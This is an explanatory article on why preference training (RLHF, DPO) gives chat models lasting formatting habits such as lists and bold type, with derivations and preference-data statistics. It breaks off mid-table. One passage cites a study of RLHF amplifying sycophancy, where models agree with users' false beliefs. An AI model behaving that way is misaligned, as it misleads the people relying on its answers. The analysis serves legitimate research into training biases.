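# How reinforcement learning from human feedback gives language models lasting formatting habits

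## Formatting habits and the training that may cause them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards answers that people prefer, or that a second model standing in for those people scores highly. It became the central step in making chat assistants around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Chat assistants since then have shown format habits, which are tendencies to use features such as lists, headings, bold type, emoji and dashes when the request does not call for them. Several researchers trace these habits to RLHF. A stronger version of this claim is that later training also fails to remove them.

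Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes two answers that show the change. Both respond to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" and come from the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The model wrote one after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers, and the other after a further round of training on preferences.

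After SFT alone, the model produced four paragraphs of continuous prose, a little under 300 words, with no markup. They gave a definition, explained why a reward function is hard to write by hand and how human feedback helps, and then described the remaining problems. After preference training, the answer was about 550 words long. It had two introductory paragraphs, a numbered list of five items, a bulleted list of four applications and a numbered list of four challenges. All thirteen items opened with a bold label, and "Applications" and "Challenges" were bold headings. The tone moved from that of a short encyclopaedia entry towards that of a training handout, though the information is similar, as Lambert remarks.

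The extra length is a little surprising, because Lambert describes the preference training as length-controlled. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), the technical report on the models, explains that the training formula divides each answer's contribution by the number of tokens (word fragments) in it, to offset the known preference of human and model judges for long answers. The formula doesn't limit how much the model may write, and it has no term for lists or bold type. However, this is only one pair of answers, which Lambert picked as an illustration, and other prompts might show a smaller difference.

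### Which habits are at issue

The most visible habits use Markdown, a plain-text notation in which symbols such as # and ** mark headings, bold type and lists. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tracks seven patterns: length, bold, lists, emoji, exclamation marks, hyperlinks and an affirmative tone. Lambert calls much the same group of habits "chattiness".

Other habits appear within ordinary sentences. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, adds the em dash, formulaic transitions and the colon that introduces a list. The em dash is not part of Markdown's syntax, but Freeburg argues that it should be grouped with the markup because Markdown text uses various dashes to mark boundaries, and the em dash is the only one that is also legitimate punctuation in prose. A model told to drop the formatting removes the bullets but can still use em dashes.

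Stock phrasing is harder to measure than asterisks, which a short script can count, and fluency is harder still. Most readers want smooth prose most of the time, so calling it a habit requires evidence that the model writes that way regardless of the request. The Tülu answer from before preference training already contains stock phrases such as "leverage human intuition", "despite these challenges" and "promising results", so preference training did not introduce this register to that model.

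### From base model to chat model

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text from a large corpus. Before post-training, the model is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it is given but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. The model supplies George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about an executive order, a treaty on plant breeders' rights and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was post-trained from the same base model, replies in two sentences and stops.

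Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for the field, learned from about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues used more than 900,000 prompts. They generally kept an existing answer if a person or a leading model had written it. They generated many other answers with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Python solutions with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SFT trains the model to imitate the example answers closely, token by token, so the model also learns to reproduce layouts that are common in them.

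The next ingredient is preference data: pairs of answers to one prompt, with a label for the one that a person or a model preferred. A pair might look like this:

For the prompt "How can I improve my sleep quality?", the preferred response has a title, headings and a numbered list, while the rejected response is one sentence recommending a regular bedtime, less caffeine and a dark room.

Lambert prints two such answers, without a label, to show how format varies. The formatted one also contains more advice, including when to see a doctor. A judge who picks it may like the list, the extra advice, or both. A label would show only which answer the judge picked, not why, and this causes much of the difficulty in this subject.

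Lambert and colleagues used GPT-4o rather than people to label most of the preference pairs for Tülu 3. They drew four answers to each prompt from a pool of models, and GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and a random answer with a lower average became the rejected one. They trained the 70B model on over 330,000 pairs. This is only loosely "human feedback", though the training that follows is the same. Layout is not one of the four criteria, so any pull towards lists would have to come from how GPT-4o rates qualities such as helpfulness.

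A reward model turns such pairs into a score. Developers usually take a language model and train it on the pairs until it gives preferred answers higher numbers than rejected ones. The standard procedure relies on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the log-odds of one answer being preferred to another equal the difference of their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

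When two responses have equal rewards, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that people will prefer either one. If one response's reward is a point higher, its chance rises to about 73%, and with a two-point gap it rises to about 88%. If lists appear more often in the preferred responses, the reward model can lower its training error by giving lists higher scores, whether or not the lists were the reason people preferred those responses.

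The policy is the language model being trained to earn high scores. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy writes fresh answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a constraint, this process can raise scores at the expense of everything else. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, normally the model as it was at the start of this training. According to Lambert, lowering β, the strength of the penalty, lets the policy move further from its starting point to earn more reward.

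Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model in the loss. It defines an answer's reward as β times the logarithm of a ratio, which is the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Training widens the gap between the rewards of preferred and rejected answers. The length-controlled version in Tülu 3 divides each log-ratio by the answer's length. Lambert and colleagues found that PPO did about as well as DPO in a lightly tuned comparison but took roughly 28 hours on two machines, compared with four hours on one machine for DPO, and they chose DPO.

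Developers have good reason to run this stage. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers with reference answers, the 70B Tülu model's length-adjusted score rose from 26.3% to 49.6% after DPO. However, the judge and the model that labelled the training pairs belong to the same family, so a shared bias toward certain styles of presentation could account for part of the gain.

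Preference training used to be the last step, but in current recipes it rarely is. Tülu 3 adds verifiable-reward training, which is reinforcement learning scored by checking the answer. An answer gets 10 points if it passes the check and zero otherwise. In mathematics the check compares the final result with the known solution, so layout doesn't affect the reward as long as the program can find the result. Some of the other prompts include checkable instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and for these layout can determine the reward. The developers of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose recipe others have followed, alternated the methods. According to Lambert, they ran verifiable-reward training, then SFT on about 800,000 examples, then a final round that mixed verifiable rewards with preference reward models. Several developers in 2026 instead finish by distillation,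 training one model to match several specialised teachers. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had nine teachers.

Companies also train models for personality. Lambert describes this "character training" as the same methods with narrower aims, and says much of it involves controlling the exact language in the training data, for instance by removing common phrases such as "Certainly". There was still little public research on it in mid-2026. Because of this training, a released assistant's prose may reflect a deliberate choice, and if a habit disappears between versions, the developer may have removed it intentionally.

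### The three links of the claim

The claim that RLHF gives models lasting formatting habits has three parts: the preference signal favours a format, training turns that preference into a habit, and the habit persists. Each part could be true even if the next is false. For example, judges might slightly prefer lists, but a strong KL penalty could keep the policy close to where it started. Or preference training might create a habit that the next round of supervised fine-tuning removes.

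Researchers can test whether the signal favours a format by studying the judges, without training a chat model. The simplest approach is to count lists and bold type in preferred and rejected answers. As in the sleep example, these counts are ambiguous, because formatted answers may also be longer or better. A cleaner test uses a counterfactual pair, two answers that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the answer with the feature, and 50% means no preference overall. A preference for a format when content is held equal is a format bias, whether or not people share it. Researchers can also use votes from public leaderboards, where visitors choose between anonymous answers, and adjust them statistically for length and formatting, a method called style control.

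To show that training creates the habit, researchers have to examine what policies write. In the most persuasive design, they train two identical copies of a model on signals that differ only in how they treat a format, then compare the copies' answers to ordinary requests. Comparing one model before and after a training stage, as with the two Tülu answers, gives weaker evidence because the stage also changes length, content and much else. Comparing different companies' released models gives weaker evidence still, because companies rarely publish the full recipe and two models may differ in every part of it.

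A formatting habit persists if it survives training that was not aimed at it or carries over into a successor model. To test for persistence, researchers need to measure the same feature on the same prompts at successive stages. Results from successor models are hard to interpret, because a developer who reuses old preference data may teach the habit again, which looks the same as survival. Researchers can also try to remove the habit. The evidence that it is lasting is stronger if it returns after several attempts to suppress it than if a small amount of extra training removes it.

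### Other sources of the same habits

Preference training is one possible cause of these habits, and web text is another. Project documentation on GitHub and answers on Stack Overflow use Markdown, and both sites supply pretraining data. Freeburg reports that even a base model produces some markup before any post-training. Freeburg sensibly treats the two causes as complementary, with pretraining making a formatting device available and later training raising or lowering its frequency. A few bullets in a base model's output therefore don't refute the RLHF account, but it would be seriously undermined if a base model used bullets as often as the finished assistant does in response to the same requests.

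SFT examples are another possible cause of formatting habits, and like RLHF they are part of post-training. The 2023 paper *LIMA* proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment teaches it which of the formats it knows to use with people. Lambert rejects this as a general account of post-training, which can now add a good deal of reasoning ability, but he accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially. If so, SFT could create a formatting habit before anyone collects preference labels. Zhang and colleagues began their preference experiments with a chat model that already favoured bold and lists, so they could observe only the amplification of those habits.

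Training on other models' answers also makes the source of a formatting habit harder to identify. When GPT-4o writes the SFT examples, a new model can learn GPT-4o's layout by imitation, and distillation from teacher models at the end of training can have the same effect. The habit might then have originated in RLHF, but during another company's training of a different model. An experimenter who examined only the new model would attribute the habit to SFT and would be right about the immediate cause.

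Structure is useful when it suits the content, as with numbered steps for a repair or a table for comparing prices. Lambert argues that style is part of the value RLHF provides, because presentation affects what a reader takes from the information, and that many users like longer, complete answers. A formatting habit is a fault when it doesn't suit the request, as when someone asks for a paragraph and gets bullets, or when it doesn't suit the content. The longer Tülu answer has a small mismatch with its content. It lists human input, the feedback loop and reward shaping as items one to three, then preference-based learning and inverse reinforcement learning as four and five. The first three are parts of a process and the last two are techniques for carrying it out, but the numbering presents all five as the same kind of thing.

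## The mathematics of how a mild preference becomes a lasting habit

An assistant trained on people's choices can format nearly everything it writes, even if people prefer formatted answers only somewhat more often than not. KL-penalised training turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. A short derivation gives the size of this effect, and applying the same formula again shows why a later round of training can leave the habit unchanged.

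### The policy that training aims at

For each prompt x, training with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

average reward of π's answers − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, and the KL term is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over answers y drawn from π.

The best policy has an exact formula. Take the reference model's probability for every possible answer, multiply it by exp(r(x,y)/β), and divide by a constant Z(x) so that the results add up to one:

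π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

To see that nothing beats π\*, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r = β log π\* − β log π_ref + β log Z. Put that in place of the reward in the first expression. The π_ref terms cancel, and what remains is

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL term is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at π = π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes this standard proof. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior over answers and the reward as evidence, so training approximates the updated belief.

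The constant Z is impossible to compute for a real language model, but it drops out of any comparison between two answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write the comparison as

log [π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β

Now suppose that a formatted answer earns a bonus b over a plain one and that the two groups of answers are otherwise equally good. Every formatted answer then carries the same extra factor exp(b/β). Adding up the formatted answers and dividing by the plain ones gives a rule for the whole group:

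odds of formatting after training = odds before training × exp(b/β)

DPO leads to the same rule because a reward gap of b between two answers is, by DPO's definition of reward, a log-odds shift of b/β.

### What a 65.5% preference does

Suppose annotators pick the structured answer 65.5% of the time, a rate taken from real preference data, and suppose format alone explains it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the bonus is the log-odds of that choice:

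b = ln(0.655 / 0.345) ≈ 0.64

Suppose also that the reference model formats 20% of its answers, so the odds of formatting are 0.25. At β = 0.1, the multiplier exp(b/β) is about 608. This raises the odds to about 152, so the trained model formats 99.35% of its answers.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Final rate, starting from 20% | Final rate, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 608 | 99% | 86% |
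| 0.5 | 3.6 | 47% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 32% | 1.9% |

The last column is for a rarer feature, emoji perhaps, with an equally large bonus.

The penalty has so little effect at β = 0.1 because the reference model already formats 20% of its answers. A policy that formats every answer, and otherwise writes like the reference model, has a KL of ln(1/0.2), or about 1.6. At β = 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.16 points of reward, while formatting the 80% of answers that used to be plain adds 0.8 × 0.64, or about 0.51 points. At β = 1, the penalty would subtract 1.6 points for the same gain, so the optimal policy formats only 32% of answers.

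GX-Chen and colleagues show that an unlikely answer becomes as probable as a likely one when its reward advantage equals β times the gap between their log-probabilities under the reference model. In a simulation with two good answers, one likelier and the other better rewarded, they predicted that the better-rewarded answer would overtake the likelier one at β ≈ 0.132, and it did so somewhere between 0.15 and 0.10. In the formatting example, formatted answers become the majority when β falls below about 0.46.

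It is hard to say which row of the table describes a real assistant, because the multiplier depends on the scale of the rewards as well as on β. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as a commonly used β. At that value, a reward gap of only 0.1 makes one of two otherwise equal answers more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so readers can't work out the multiplier if a developer publishes β alone.

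The example also makes the strong assumptions that training reaches the optimum and that the 65.5% reflects only format. If format accounted for only half of b, and the rest came from better content that the policy could supply equally well in prose, the final rate at β = 0.1 would be 86% instead of 99%. The example also treats b as a single number, although the formula applies to each prompt separately. If raters dislike bullets in a condolence letter and the reward model has learned this, b is negative there and training makes bullets rarer. A formatting habit forms only if the bonus is positive on requests that don't call for the format, either because raters like it there too or because the reward model has generalised from other prompts.

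Collecting more labels would not shrink the bonus, because independent errors average out as a dataset grows but a bias in one direction does not. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this point about a different bias, the effect of stressful working conditions on raters. That effect is a hypothesis and its size has not been measured, but the statistical point doesn't depend on it and would also apply to a shared liking for lists.

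### Preference collapse

In the example, about a third of the choices went to the plain answer, but a policy trained at β = 0.1 almost never writes one. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a policy should produce answers in the proportions in which people prefer them. They show that the standard method generally doesn't, even with a perfect reward model. For two competing answers, the policy matches people's preferences when β = 1 and the reference model is evenly split. Otherwise, the policy combines the reference model's proportions with people's preferences. In the table, a policy that starts at 20% formatted answers ends below the 65.5% that people chose at β = 1 and above it at β = 0.1.

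Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse." If the reference model gives one of the two answers a probability of practically 0 or 1, multiplying the odds changes nothing, and the policy keeps that probability whatever people prefer. They argue that stopping training early reduces the bias but can't remove it, because the target is itself biased.

They also looked for the extreme case in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt, they generated two answers at random and compared their probabilities. Under the reference model, one answer was very often overwhelmingly more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is responsible, since an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and usually shrinks with each added token. This limits what can be concluded about formatting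 from the result, because two particular answers can differ in probability by an enormous factor even when formatted answers as a group make up a moderate 20% of the output.

Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with one that favours variety among reasonable answers. It cut the mismatch between the policy and the reward model's preferences by about 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. It also made the Llama answers longer, which a developer worried about padding might not want. At β = 0.1, the average length was 131 under standard training and between 207 and 256 under the new penalty, depending on its setting.

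Matching proportions isn't obviously the right goal. If 65.5% of people prefer structure, a model that always supplies it pleases 65.5% of them, while a model that supplies it at random 65.5% of the time pleases only about 55%. Maximising reward means always making the majority's choice, which is a defensible policy for a single question. The trouble with formatting comes from applying the majority's taste to people and requests that it doesn't fit.

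### Familiar phrasing

Fluency needs a slightly different treatment, because there is no feature to count. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters favour text that feels familiar, and they use a base model's log-probability as the measure of familiarity. The reward then has two main parts:

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

The first part is how good the answer really is, and α is the weight that raters put on typicality. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

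π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x,y)/β)

An exponent above 1 shifts probability from less likely answers to more likely ones. For example, four equally good ways to open a paragraph might have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% under the reference model. An exponent of 2 changes these to about 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%. Raters need only a slight preference for the familiar to favor the stock opening, because the options are otherwise equally good.

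To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer that was more probable under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave lower estimates, between 0.46 and 0.49.

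In a separate check on four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs. The effect was modest but appeared in every combination of model and dataset. One dataset had labels from GPT-4, so the effect is not limited to human raters.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from the average log-probability per token, but the exponent applies to the probability of the whole answer. It would therefore be wrong to put α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 straight into the exponent, which would give 6.7. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for an answer of L tokens is 1 + α/(βL), or about 1.6 for a ten-token answer and about 1.02 for a 300-token one. So the derivation supports a strong pull towards the stock joke or the stock one-line reply, and a much weaker one for whole essays. Even a weak pull can decide between closely matched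 answers. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had about 1.42 times the odds of the better rating, and at β = 0.1 a reward difference of that size multiplies its odds under the policy by about 33.

There is also some doubt about what α measures, because the regression may attribute some effects of ordinary quality to familiarity. Two answers with equal correctness ratings can still differ in clarity, completeness and layout, and a base model may well assign higher probability to clearer writing. Also, not all models end up too uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that outputs can be more varied than the text they are meant to resemble, depending on the model and dataset.

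A format bonus can make a minority practice nearly universal, as in the 20% example, whereas sharpening only strengthens the choice that was already most likely. Sharpening could plausibly entrench a stock transition, but it can't by itself explain why a model that rarely used bullets came to use them constantly, which requires a reward that favours bullets specifically.

### A second stage that ignores format

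Suppose the developer now trains the 99.35% model again, this time with a reward that has nothing to do with format, such as whether the final number in a mathematics problem is right. As is usual, the penalty anchors the new policy to the model from the previous stage. The rule for the odds applies again, with b = 0:

odds after stage two = odds after stage one × exp(0/β) = odds after stage one

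When formatted and plain answers earn equal rewards, lowering β doesn't change the habit, because a reward difference of zero divided by any β is still zero. GX-Chen and colleagues prove the same result for individual answers with equal rewards, and apply it to verifiable-reward training, where every correct answer typically earns the same score. They were concerned about rare but correct solutions that training never promotes. Similarly, if a heavily formatted model rarely gives plain answers, training with equal rewards won't make them more common relative to formatted ones.

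Changes in the log-odds add up across training stages. A stage that neither favors nor discourages the format adds nothing, and a second round of preference training with the same bonus and the same β would multiply the odds by 608 again.

The reference model matters as much as the reward. If the second stage used the original model, which formatted 20% of its answers, as its reference, the optimal policy under a format-neutral reward would again format 20%, because the penalty would remove the habit. This kind of persistence therefore results partly from the engineering choice to start each stage from the previous stage's model and keep the policy near it.

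Some developers drop the KL penalty, but *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) gives reasons to think the policy still mostly stays close to the starting model. In on-policy training, which includes PPO, the policy learns only from answers it has just written, so each update shifts probability among answers that were already reasonably likely. The paper proves, in a simplified setting with rewards of either 0 or 1, that this process ends at the policy closest to the starting model in KL divergence, out of all the policies that always succeed. If any policy is possible, this is the starting model's distribution with the wrong answers removed.

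Their result makes it possible to calculate what happens if format slightly affects success. Suppose plain answers are right 60% of the time and formatted ones only 50%. Removing the wrong answers cuts the odds of formatting by a sixth, from 152 to about 127. The rate of formatting falls only from 99.35% to 99.2%, even though plain answers are clearly better at the task.

*RL's Razor* compared reinforcement learning with SFT on the same prompts. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up objects. The reinforcement learning used only a success-or-failure reward, with no KL penalty. As the models trained with reinforcement learning improved at the new task, their scores on unrelated benchmarks stayed nearly level, while SFT models with similar gains on the new task lost much of their earlier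 ability.

Shenfeld and colleagues then found that the KL between the original and retrained models, measured on the new task, predicted how much the models forgot. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. They also tried a version of reinforcement learning that never learns from wrong answers, and it behaved like the ordinary kind, which suggests that on-policy sampling is the cause.

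These experiments measured capabilities and did not count bullet points, so extending the result to formatting is an inference. It seems reasonable because a policy that stays close to its starting distribution can only slightly change how often it formats, but a model's style can shift while its benchmark scores hold steady.

### What it takes to undo the habit

In the idealised model, reversing the habit takes an opposing reward equal to β times the log of the odds ratio. To return from 99.35% to 20%, the odds must fall by a factor of 608. At β = 0.1, that takes a penalty of 0.1 × ln(608), or 0.64 points per formatted answer. The habit therefore lasts until an opposing reward is applied, but it has no special resistance to change, since the penalty needed is exactly the size of the original bonus.

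In practice the push often has no effect, because an on-policy method can reward plain answers only when the policy writes some. A common method samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores them relative to one another. If every answer in a group is formatted, they all incur the same penalty and their relative scores don't change, so the policy learns nothing about format from that group. When 99.35% of answers are formatted, only about 5% of groups of eight contain at least one plain answer. At the original rate of 20%, about 83% of groups would have contained both kinds.

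*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a formula for how much light optimisation changes the rate of a trait. The paper studies models that agree with a user's false beliefs, but the result holds for any trait that an answer either has or lacks. The change is approximately p(1 − p) times the average reward gap, divided by β, where p is the starting rate. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.16 at a 20% rate and 0.0065 at 99.35%, so the same reward at first moves the rate about 25 times less when it opposes an entrenched habit than it did when the habit was new.

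This makes correction slow to start, but not impossible. With 128 prompts in a training step, six or seven groups would still include a plain answer, and a lone plain answer among seven formatted ones gets a very high relative score. Correction speeds up as plain answers become more common. But if a policy never writes plain answers, no reward can raise their odds from zero.

SFT on plain text avoids the problem because it trains on supplied examples, which raises the probability of a plain answer whether or not the policy would have written it. In a simplified policy where a single logit controls the choice between formatted and plain answers, and plain answers have a probability of 0.65%, one SFT example produces a gradient about 150 times as large as the average on-policy sample does with a reward difference of one point.

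That directness can damage the model's earlier abilities if the examples also differ from its own writing in other ways, as SFT did in *RL's Razor*. The choice of examples mattered more than the algorithm, though. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train a model on the outputs of one already trained by reinforcement learning, it retained as much of its earlier abilities as that model had.

### Where the idealisation fails

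Real training runs stop before they reach π\*. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure towards a few outcomes, and that the KL penalty only counteracts it. Under the paper's idealised learning dynamics, the log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly, so log-odds are the natural scale for judging an unfinished run. A run that stops halfway between 20% and 99.35% on that scale would already format about 86% of its answers. A corrective run that stops halfway back to 20% would also leave the rate at about 86%, so anyone reading the outputs could mistake real progress for failure.

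The formula also treats every prompt as a separate problem, while a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on mathematics changes weights that also affect how the model writes a cover letter. A second stage with no reward for format can therefore still raise or lower the formatting rate as a side effect. The forgetting in *RL's Razor* is a side effect of this kind. Shared parameters can also spread a habit from prompts where raters liked lists to prompts that raters never judged. It is therefore best to treat the exact persistence in the derivation as a default from which real models may depart.

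Few rewards are uncorrelated with format, since structured answers often differ from plain ones in other ways. Shapira and colleagues show that a trait becomes more common whenever it correlates with high reward among the reference model's answers, so lists can become more common even if no one prefers them.

Formatting can become more common even when formatted answers score worse on average. Suppose every plain answer scores 0, while nine in ten formatted answers score −1 and the rest, which are unusually thorough, score 2. Formatted answers are then worse by 0.7 points on average. At β = 0.5, exp(r/β) gives so much weight to the thorough answers that the odds of formatting still rise more than fivefold. At β = 5, the same rewards would make formatting slightly rarer. Someone who compared only the average scores of formatted and plain answers would predict a decline in both cases.

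## Do people choose formatted answers? Evidence from preference data

The calculations above assumed that annotators pick a structured answer about two times in three, and that they pick it because of the structure. Preference datasets and leaderboard votes provide some evidence on both assumptions. Preferred answers contain more lists and bold type than rejected ones, but they are also longer and probably come more often from better models. When researchers control for length and model quality, formatting seems to account for very little of the preference.

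### Formatting in preferred and rejected answers

Zhang and colleagues counted formatting patterns in four preference datasets. People supplied all the labels in only one of them, a set of about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors choose between two anonymous answers. GPT-4 labelled two others. In AlpacaEval, it compared answers from 258 models with its own. In UltraFeedback, it rated answers on the same four criteria that Lambert and colleagues used for Tülu 3. The fourth dataset, RLHFlow, merges many open collections whose labels come from a mix of sources.

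The table gives the percentage of answers with each feature, with preferred answers before the slash and rejected answers after it.

| Dataset | Labels from | Bold | Lists | Emoji | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 7.61 / 4.54 | 38.84 / 31.67 | 0.73 / 0.62 | 1.20 / 1.08 |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 42.76 / 16.78 | 61.73 / 49.96 | 1.99 / 1.40 | 1.58 / 1.32 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 3.15 / 2.62 | 34.52 / 27.88 | 1.08 / 1.00 | 3.17 / 2.32 |
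| RLHFlow | Mixed | 2.40 / 1.74 | 14.99 / 10.77 | 0.49 / 0.61 | 2.15 / 1.89 |

The Arena percentages imply that when only one of the two answers had a list, that answer won at least 55% of the time. For bold, the minimum is 63%. The exact rates can't be worked out from these percentages because in many pairs both answers had the feature or neither did. If one answer having a list made the other no more or less likely to have one, the rate for lists would be about 58%. The actual rate is probably higher, because a question that invites a list will often get one in both answers.

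Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 typically prefers these features more strongly than people do. That conclusion depends largely on AlpacaEval, where the gap for bold is 26 percentage points. GPT-4 wrote one of the two answers in every AlpacaEval pair, so if it uses a lot of bold and usually wins, bold will be more common among the preferred answers whatever the judge thinks of it. In UltraFeedback, the gap for lists is about the same as in the human votes, and the gap for bold is smaller. People and GPT-4 also judged different answers to different questions, so the table can't really show which of them likes formatting more.

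The size of the gap also depends on how researchers draw the pairs. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues used about 340,000 UltraFeedback pairs instead of 61,000, and the gap for lists was 11 points instead of 7. Still, some of GPT-4's choices seem to depend on format alone. In one example from the earlier version, two models had to categorize a news headline. Both answered "Arts & Culture", and GPT-4 preferred the answer in bold.

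In the paper's published counts, emoji and hyperlinks are both slightly more common in the answers that people preferred, and the same is true for GPT-4. The paper nevertheless states that GPT-4 favors them and people do not. A misprint in the earlier version may explain the discrepancy. That version gives the emoji rate as 0.073% in preferred Arena answers and 0.62% in rejected ones, which would indicate a strong dislike. The published version changes the first figure to 0.73% but keeps the sentence about people's taste.

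The human preference for emoji is very weak, if it exists. In nearly 50,000 pairs, the numbers of preferred and rejected answers with emoji differ by only about 55. The difference for links is about 60, and both differences are roughly two standard errors. In RLHFlow, emoji are more common among the rejected answers. A reward model could therefore learn to reward or penalize emoji depending on which dataset its developer chose, whereas all four datasets would teach it to reward lists and bold.

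### Where the 65.5% comes from

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, flagged list-style formatting in 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, a collection used to train several leading open reward models. When only one answer in a pair had such formatting, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. The corresponding figure for technical jargon was 54.4%. The sample is fairly small, so if a third of the pairs differed in formatting, random error alone would be about three points in either direction.

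Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these labels as the choices of human annotators, which is doubtful for at least some of the data. Skywork combines several existing datasets, including HelpSteer2, OffsetBias and WildGuard. People rated the answers in HelpSteer2, but the pairs in OffsetBias were built to counter biases in reward models, so its preferred answers depend more on the dataset's design than on anyone's taste.

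It is therefore safer to treat 65.5% as how often structured answers carry the "preferred" label in Skywork, a widely used training mixture. The figure helps predict what a reward model will learn from Skywork, but it is a poor estimate of how often people prefer lists.

### Why better models make lists look popular

Even with purely human labels, a rate like 65.5% could arise if no voter cared about layout. Suppose a strong model wins 70% of its contests against a weak one, whatever the formatting. The strong model uses lists in 60% of its answers and the weak model in 20%. Only the strong model has a list in 48% of contests, and only the weak model has one in 8%. The answer with the list then wins

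(0.48 × 0.7 + 0.08 × 0.3) / (0.48 + 0.08) ≈ 64%

of the contests in which just one answer has a list. Anyone who counted lists in the winning and losing answers would find a strong preference for lists that no voter has.

Real leaderboards resemble this example to some extent. Zhang and colleagues examined five models that ranked highly on AlpacaEval and found bold type in 54% to 96% of their answers, compared with 17% of the rejected answers in the benchmark as a whole. The cause is unclear. Better models may format more, perhaps because their developers did more preference training, or GPT-4 may have ranked these models highly partly because of the bold type. Both could be true, and we can't tell which by counting bold type in winning and losing answers.

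A reward model's input includes the text of the two answers but not which model wrote each one. If lists are a reliable sign of a strong model, the reward model can learn to favour lists from the votes of people who were indifferent to format. A large enough reward model might instead learn to recognise better content directly, but the labels don't require it to.

### Chatbot Arena's style control

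Style control deals with this problem by estimating each model's strength and the effect of formatting together. LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena, introduced the method there and explains it in *Does style matter?* (2024).

The ordinary leaderboard applies the Bradley–Terry model to whole language models instead of single answers. Each model m has a strength θ_m, and the log-odds that model A beats model B equal θ_A − θ_B. Style control adds four terms:

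log-odds that A wins = θ_A − θ_B + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × lists + γ₃ × headings + γ₄ × bold

Each term compares the two answers on one feature. For length, it is the difference in tokens divided by the total, (A − B)/(A + B), which LMSYS then rescales so that the coefficients are comparable. Dividing by the total makes a 20-token difference count for more when the answers are short. Before rescaling, answers of 20 and 40 tokens score 0.33 in absolute value, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens score 0.02. For lists, the formula gives one list against none the same score as ten against none, so it can't be used to tell whether voters tire of lists after the first.

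Logistic regression then finds the strengths and the γ coefficients that best predict the votes. In the example of the strong and weak models, the difference in strength would account for the result, and the coefficient for lists would be near zero.

LMSYS published its coefficients in August 2024. The project later became LMArena, which published a second set in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* in April 2025, from a regression that also included emoji and emotional tone.

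| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
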